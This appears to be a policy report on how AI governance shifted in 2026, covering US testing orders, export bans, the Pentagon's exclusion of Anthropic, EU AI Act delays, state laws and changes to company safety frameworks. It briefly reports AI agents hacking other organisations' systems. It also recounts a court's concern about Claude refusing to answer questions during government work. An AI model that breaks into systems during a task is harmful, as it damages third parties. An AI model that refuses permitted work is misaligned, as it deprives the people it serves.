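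Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* keeps the leaked draft's title, its role for the NSA and its disclaimer about licensing. The biggest known change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London foreign policy institute, attributes the cut to lobbying.

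The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although Chatham House describes them as coming before general release. Suppose a developer plans to give partners access on 1 September and release the model publicly on 1 November. The government could start testing on 2 August, about 90 days before the public release. If the draft's 90 days ended at public release, as Frazier and Rozenshtein's description suggests, the government would lose almost no time with this model, but it would lose 60 days with a model that went straight to the public.

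There was also a practical argument for a shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, and both doubt that the testing centre has enough staff to handle that many. The consultancy EY presents the redrafting as deliberation within the administration over how to balance innovation against security. That account fits the final text fairly well but explains the cancellation poorly, since the White House had already sent out invitations.

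Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, though with criticisms. Any of the companies could still decline to take part.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, the administration used its powers over exports to bar non-US nationals from using Anthropic's new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ten days earlier, it had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the disclaimer covered only the order's own testing section and not these separate powers. The ban applied even to foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. A day later, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

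According to Anthropic, the government allowed it on 26 June to offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

The executive branch could impose and remove the ban without outside approval, because export controls are mostly exempt from public comment and court review. A company could still bring a constitutional challenge, but the ban ended before any lawsuit was likely to produce a final ruling.

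The government also used informal requests. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because officials had asked it to. On a date that isn't public, officials also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

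Developers could lawfully have refused both requests, but a company that depends on the goodwill of the Commerce Department and the Pentagon may not feel free to do so. A request also leaves opponents with little to challenge in court. Such requests are probably the easiest kind of policy to reverse and the hardest to predict, since outsiders may learn of one only after it has ended.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

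The White House Accord of 29 September needed only the consent of the companies that signed it, and several refused. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which could later become law. Trump also ordered agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Business Standard reports that the order gave the government 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

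Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so Trump can dissolve it as easily as he created it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation.

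Before its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they had to report security incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders as saying that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But no new law backed this demand. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes to examine whether companies should be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so any penalty would have to come from existing law.

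CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Sacks will lead the task force's study of AI risks. His call stopped the May order, and leading the study will let him help decide what evidence the government considers next. That doesn't make the study wrong, but it gives companies good reason to watch appointments as closely as test results.

Congress had little part in these decisions. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators didn't know about the plan for the Force before Trump announced it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

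The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company should have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor, and should have announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

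These dates make the Accord more useful because outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the Accord still can't be enforced. The Force is also due to end 12 days after the final deadline, so it will have very little time to deal with a company that misses a deadline unless Trump extends its term.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the only one of these cases in which courts have reviewed the government's decision. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the dispute began because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a *supply-chain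 risk*, a supplier whose products could endanger government systems. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. Chatham House notes that no US company had received this designation before.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the difference in their wording decided much of the litigation. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person".

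On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the first statute and permanently blocked that designation. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against Anthropic under FASCSA. It reviewed the same basic facts but concluded that the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

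According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because the decision involved national security. The judges pointed to one agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. They reasoned that a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths, whatever its developer's motives. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the other statute, required malicious intent.

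The ruling also shows that procedural rules can give little protection. FASCSA requires the government to follow certain steps before it excludes a supplier. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon didn't follow them, but the majority treated this as harmless error. The Supreme Court was far stricter with the highway safety agency in *State Farm*. Judges seem to defer much more to the executive when it cites national security, as it often does for AI.

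Anthropic's win in California has therefore had a limited effect. The FASCSA order still applies, and contractors must remove Anthropic's products when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had given itself until 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities. Yet Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos in cyber operations. Such conduct makes it hard for contractors to tell how dangerous the Pentagon considers the company.

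On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found reasons later. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the September ruling is not yet secure.

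The case matters for safety policy because Anthropic lost business over limits it had set on its own model. The former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion. Under a directive of 5 June, agencies are to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology, which applies similar pressure more widely. The government can reply that it is entitled to buy tools that do what it needs. That is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for making contractors remove Anthropic's products too.

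### Whether Congress would provide stability

Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude from the cancelled May order that stability will have to come from Congress, at least while a phone call can change the president's mind. They argue that the government will stay involved in AI even if a voluntary testing system is stopped, because officials still want access to dangerous models and obtain it through private deals, case by case. Companies that can't tell whether a new model is safe may hesitate to use it. A White House without an agreed procedure has to improvise when a serious threat appears, and is likely to go too far.

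They published this on 26 May, and the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models came 17 days later. By then Trump had signed the testing order, but it gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary system, so there was still no settled procedure. The ban matches their prediction well. They weren't neutral, since Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier proposed a similar testing period.

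Their conclusion needs a qualification, because statutes also enabled some of the sharpest actions of 2026. FASCSA is an act of Congress, and so is the law behind the government's export controls. Both give officials broad discretion, which a president can use one way in June and another way in July. A new AI statute that only required the Commerce Department to restrict dangerous models might therefore lead to as many reversals as there are now. To steady policy, Congress would have to specify what evidence justifies a restriction, how long it can last without renewal and who reviews it. Judges would also have to enforce those terms, which the D.C. Circuit declined to do with FASCSA's procedures.

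Chatham House makes the broader criticism that unpredictable policy confuses markets, harms investors and makes other countries less willing to cooperate on AI risks. It also argues that restricting a finished model doesn't slow the development of the next one, and that shutting out foreign testing institutes weakens the evidence available to everybody. The EU's loss of access supports the point about cooperation. The claim about investors is plausible, given that companies invest about 5% less in election years, but Chatham House gives no figures on how Anthropic's investors reacted.

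Two of these objections concern the content of the June ban, and they would be stronger if the ban had lasted. If it was as harmful as Chatham House believes, lifting it after 18 days was much better than keeping it for the sake of consistency. Chatham House accepts that many companies and allies would welcome the change.

### Which reversals corrected mistakes

Events in 2026 could support a good case for flexible policy. The administration came to office opposed to regulating frontier models, but it adopted a testing system within about two months of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. Cameron calls this a fundamental shift. Congress rarely moves that fast. If a 2025 statute had banned federal testing of new models, supporters of testing would have needed 60 senators to change it while the evidence about Mythos was accumulating.

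The order of 2 June is the clearest case of a policy change that followed new evidence. The Accord is probably another, because it came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. In both cases, the evidence better explains why the government acted than why the action took the form it did. Nothing in the incidents suggested that voluntary controls would be enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

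The June ban is harder to judge. Security concerns led to it, and officials could see within a day that it had cut off American users as well as foreign ones. That was new evidence about the ban's harms, and easing it for that reason would count as error correction. But the same facts would have given Anthropic and its customers reason to lobby. Chatham House's account of the 18 days mentions no new finding about how dangerous the models were, though officials could have had classified test results.

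Dropping the request about British testing probably also corrected a mistake, since another competent tester can find faults that American officials miss. The reason isn't public, so the decision might equally have been a diplomatic favour.

Lobbying and personal influence best explain the cancellation in May. Mythos's capabilities had not declined between 20 May, when the White House sent out the invitations, and the cancellation on 21 May. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 followed an election, and the exclusion of Anthropic followed a failed contract negotiation. The Pentagon cited evidence about Claude's refusals, but Hegseth announced his decision before completing the formal determination.

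Flexibility also looks less valuable because the government was correcting its own recent mistakes. It had decided on both the June ban and the British request without public comment or outside approval. A slower procedure would have delayed their removal, but it might also have stopped officials from adopting them in that form.

The number of reversals is a poor measure of the damage they did. The May cancellation delayed a voluntary testing system by 12 days and may have improved it slightly. The January 2025 revocation was a single, widely expected event, but it ended the federal duty on developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. Almost 21 months later, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter proposing to study whether developers should have a legal duty to report security incidents.

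## AI legislation passed, delayed and rewritten

Legislatures have revised AI laws before finding out how well they work, even though they usually can't change a policy in a day as a president can. In 2026 Colorado replaced its main AI statute 47 days before it was due to take effect. The European Union postponed the longest list of duties in its AI Act six days before they were due to apply. California had already enacted a weaker version of a bill that its governor had vetoed, and Congress has spent more than a year arguing over whether states should make such laws.

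### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules start to apply on different dates over three years. Its longest list of duties applies to *high-risk* systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or works as a safety component in a lift. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In July 2026 the EU moved several of these dates through an *omnibus*, a law that amends several others at once. The table compares the original dates with those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

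| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
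| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, took effect on schedule. Developers had to comply with them from August 2025. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand information, order safety measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models.

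An EU regulation normally needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Negotiators hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still divided over products that EU safety law already covers. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years.

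The approaching deadline probably explains much of this speed, since veto players can agree quickly when they all dislike what will happen otherwise. If the talks had failed, the duties for high-risk uses would have started on 2 August without the technical standards that tell companies how to meet them.

Supporters of the omnibus argued that the original timetable had become unworkable. In the preamble, the European Union blames late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and warns that starting on time would have significantly raised costs. Opponents replied that people would go without protection while companies kept deploying the systems. In November 2025, more than 120 campaign groups and trade unions had asked the Commission to drop the wider package of digital reforms, which they saw as a rollback of rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities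 also expressed concern about the delay.

Parliament obtained a ban on "nudification" apps in return for its consent. The Commission's proposal had not included one, but a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, broke out soon afterwards. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, described the ban as "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Cox and McCubbins warned that veto players demand favours in return for agreeing, and in this case the favour was a stricter rule.

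Parliament and the Council also restored some of what the Commission had tried to remove. The proposal would have ended providers' duty to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that they consider harmless. The final law keeps this duty but shortens the registration form. The proposal would also have ended companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" this understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The final law also removes AI in machinery from the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

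The final law is also more predictable than the proposal. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it declared the standards ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Legislators made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan around them, but are no longer assured of having the standards by then.

The delay can permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk duties. The duties don't apply to a system that was already on sale when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring system in March 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting them. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale. AI companies update their products often, which can end the exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August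 2030 regardless.

### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it hadn't overridden any governor since about 1980. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the weaker bill he signed a year later, is open to the same objection because it applies only above a set level of computing power used in training.

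The bill lost its toughest parts after the veto. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 covers only developers and has no shutdown rule, and neither do any of the later state bills that CSIS compared. SB 53 also has lower penalties, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train.

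After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that proposed third-party evaluations of models. California legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July but removed it before the final vote. SB 53 now only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law.

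The audit duty then returned in Illinois, where a new law requires an independent audit every year, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). A developer normally has one safety framework for the whole country, so an audit required by Illinois could also inform people in California. But relying on the strictest state makes audits vulnerable, because a single federal preemption law could remove that state's rule and leave no other audit requirement in place.

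CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that matched industry practice became law. Such laws require little that careful developers don't already do. Their main value may be to stop developers from quietly dropping those practices later.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the clearest American example of an AI statute that legislators passed, postponed and then replaced, though it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). It was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in the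 2025 session, and in a special session that August they could agree only to move the date to 30 June 2026.

After two years of deadlock, Polis convened a working group of interested parties, and legislators adopted its plan largely intact. With the terms already settled, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, 13 days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed it 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026).

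The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to take care against discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes badly for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The law clearly covers workers and job applicants. It also removes the old law's exemption for some small businesses, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

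The bill "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In effect, it removes the duty to prevent discrimination and adds new rights to be told about decisions and to contest them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the bill removed important testing requirements. James Coleman, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it protects consumers and is "reasonable for businesses to comply with".

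The old law never took effect, so nobody could test either view against experience. Businesses had raised the same worries about its cost in 2024. Lawsuits by xAI and the US Justice Department added pressure, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on them.

The experience of companies that prepared early gives some support to the planning claim. The 2024 law gave legal protection to businesses that followed a recognised risk management standard, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. The new law removes this protection, so a company that adopted a standard mainly for that protection wasted some of the money it spent doing so.

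The new law's scope is also unsettled. The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, and 葉 reports that the attorney general has asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for material influence. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can penalise them.

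### The contest over state laws

Supporters of federal preemption first tried to stop state AI laws without putting anything in their place. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have cut off some federal funds to states that enforced AI laws over the next ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed the amendment (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even the provision's author, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But budget bills of this kind can't be filibustered, so its supporters needed only a simple majority and couldn't get one.

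A second attempt, late in 2025, also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that both attempts involved attaching preemption to unrelated bills, and that Republican leaders then considered adding it to a package on children's online safety.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC, which Butler leads, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state statute. No court had ruled on the question by late November.

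Federal pressure can change a state's policy even without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Other things probably influenced that election, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

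On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing how developers build AI models. In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", and that state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards.

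Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't be a basis for productive dialogue. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

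Filed as one bill, the draft would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, each able to hold it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the drafters split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills, mostly on research and training, got through the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Its ban on new state obligations for developers covered risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

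After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan rewrote that clause. Her outline of 19 November makes the federal rules a minimum, so they would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

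A federal minimum would protect state laws from being weakened, but judges would have to decide which laws are stronger. If the federal law required an audit every six months and an incident report within three days, while a state required an audit every year and a report within one day, the state law would be weaker on audits and stronger on incidents. It isn't obvious which law judges would find stronger overall, and if they compared the laws duty by duty, developers would have to follow a mixture of both.

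A Democratic House is unlikely to accept the June version, and a president who wants a light national standard has little reason to sign the November one. Neither side has the votes to enact its version alone, so the deadlock in Congress protects state laws from federal repeal, though it also prevents a federal safety law.

### Laws designed for revision

Some of these laws also let officials update parts of them without passing a new law. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties for its developer. The Commission can change this threshold through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

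This procedure requires a change's opponents, rather than its supporters, to build a majority. An ordinary amendment needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council. A delegated act takes effect unless 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or a qualified majority of governments, vote against it. The Commission could therefore lower the threshold to keep up with cheaper training, or raise it, without most politicians paying attention.

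Under terms the European Union confirmed in the omnibus, the Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either body can also revoke the power at any time. The omnibus gave the Commission a similar power to limit high-risk duties for products where other EU law already gives equal protection, and required it to use that power by August 2027. Whether this removes duplication or weakens the Act will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "equal".

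California left more control to its legislature than the EU did. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must make recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but they take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. This protects less against drift than the EU's procedure, though a yearly report may embarrass legislators who let the law fall behind.

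Mandatory reviews are weaker still, because they require an agency to reconsider a rule but not to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs amending. The new ban on nudification was added during the omnibus negotiations, after the Grok scandal. This timing suggests that public anger contributed more to the ban than the review clause did. But the scandal broke after the Commission had made its proposal, so the late addition isn't evidence that the Commission had neglected its duty to review the list.

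### What happens when laws expire

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have imposed duties on developers in exchange for limits on state laws. The duties and the main limits would both have expired after three years. Blocked state laws would then generally have become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

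US states have tested sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which certain agencies would close on a fixed date unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) that 36 states had adopted such laws, and that a dozen had already repealed or suspended them. Supporters had hoped that regular reviews would close useless agencies. The reviews took a lot of staff time and seldom closed an important agency, though they did change how agencies worked.

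Reviews seem to work better when someone has the staff and the duty to do them. In Texas, a permanent commission examines each agency before its expiry date and advises the legislature on what to change. Even so, in 2017 the legislature ended its session without renewing the state medical board, and the lieutenant governor used the need to save the board to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one on which toilets transgender people could use. If a federal AI law needed renewal, politicians could use the deadline in the same way.

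Expiry dates in the USA Patriot Act led first to routine renewals and later to a real review. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in October 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed one of the other two several times with little change, while the government secretly used that provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. At the next expiry date, in June 2015, Congress let the provision lapse briefly and then banned the bulk collection. The deadline gave opponents a chance to end the programme, but they could use it only because they now knew the programme existed.

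A law can also expire before there is enough evidence to judge its effect. The 1994 US federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years, in September 2004. The Senate had voted 52 to 47 that March to attach an extension to another bill, but the bill failed and the House never voted on renewal. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), Christopher Koper judged that it was still too early to measure the ban's effect on gun crime, largely because it had exempted the millions of weapons and magazines that people already owned. The EU's exemption for AI systems already on sale could make its rules for high-risk systems hard to evaluate for the same reason.

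Sunset clauses may be most useful for getting a law passed. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 were more likely to become law if they had a sunset clause. That fits Dziuda and Loeper's model, in which legislators refuse a useful change because they fear they won't be able to reverse it.

Three years is a short time to gather evidence on an AI safety law. With an audit every six months, the June draft would have produced at most six audits of each developer before it expired, and fewer because the government first had to license the auditors. A rare accident might well not happen in that time, whether or not the law was working. But a longer period is also risky because the technology changes. A law could require auditors to publish their findings a year before it expires, so that legislators can review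 them.

### Whether postponement is a quiet reversal

The case that the EU was only correcting its timetable is fairly good. The standards were late. The Commission had a code of practice ready for the AI Act's general-purpose model rules in July 2025, and those rules started on time, whereas the high-risk rules had no equivalent support and were delayed. Most of the high-risk duties also survived the omnibus, although the EU could have used the same procedure to remove them all.

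But the delay also served a wider political aim. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. One of them contained the AI delay, but late AI standards were not the reason for the other nine. The delay was also hard to foresee from official statements. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman said there was "no stop the clock", but the Commission proposed a delay less than five months later.

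Other EU laws that were postponed have had different outcomes. In April 2025 the EU postponed sustainability reporting for thousands of companies, and by the end of the year legislators had agreed to exempt most of them permanently. It has postponed its law against importing goods from deforested land twice, by a year each time. In 2020, when the pandemic had overwhelmed hospitals and manufacturers, it delayed its medical device rules by a year. Those rules have applied since May 2021, although legislators later gave older devices more time. These are only a few cases, but a delay with a specific, temporary cause seems more likely to end as planned than one that is part of a campaign against regulation, and the AI omnibus has elements of both.

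Colorado's case is stronger evidence for the suspicious view of delays. Legislators postponed the 2024 Act because they couldn't agree on how to change it, then used the extra time to remove its main duties. The original timetable was a minor part of the dispute. The delay also allowed a better-prepared compromise, which almost everyone in the legislature accepted, so a quiet reversal isn't necessarily bad.

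Delay can also make further delay more likely. Suppose a company can prepare for the high-risk rules now for €10 million, or wait and spend €15 million in a rush if the rules start on time and nothing if the EU postpones them again. Preparing now is cheaper on average only if the company thinks the chance of the rules starting on time is above two-thirds. If the first postponement has lowered its estimate to 50%, it will wait, because waiting then costs an average of €7.5 million. If many companies do the same, few will be ready as the date approaches, and legislators will hear the same complaints as before.

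Legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have its supporting measures ready "to avoid further delays", but the preamble is not legally binding. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on how the AI rules fit with existing product law. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If another EU postponement took as long as the last one, it would need several months, so it would probably have to be proposed by spring 2027, before anyone knew whether the guidance would be late.

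## How AI companies have rewritten their safety policies

Anthropic needs only its board's approval to rewrite its main safety policy, whereas rewriting an AI law can take a legislature a few months even when it hurries. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. One of them dropped the company's best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks, and both can use weaker safeguards if competitors do.

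### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
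| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, without the pause pledge |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | New definition of automated AI research |
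| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More outside oversight of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Automated AI research redefined again |

The first four revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came 222 days apart on average, and the next four about 34 days apart. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change. The board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can choose some of the directors. The trust cannot veto changes, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without a waiting period.

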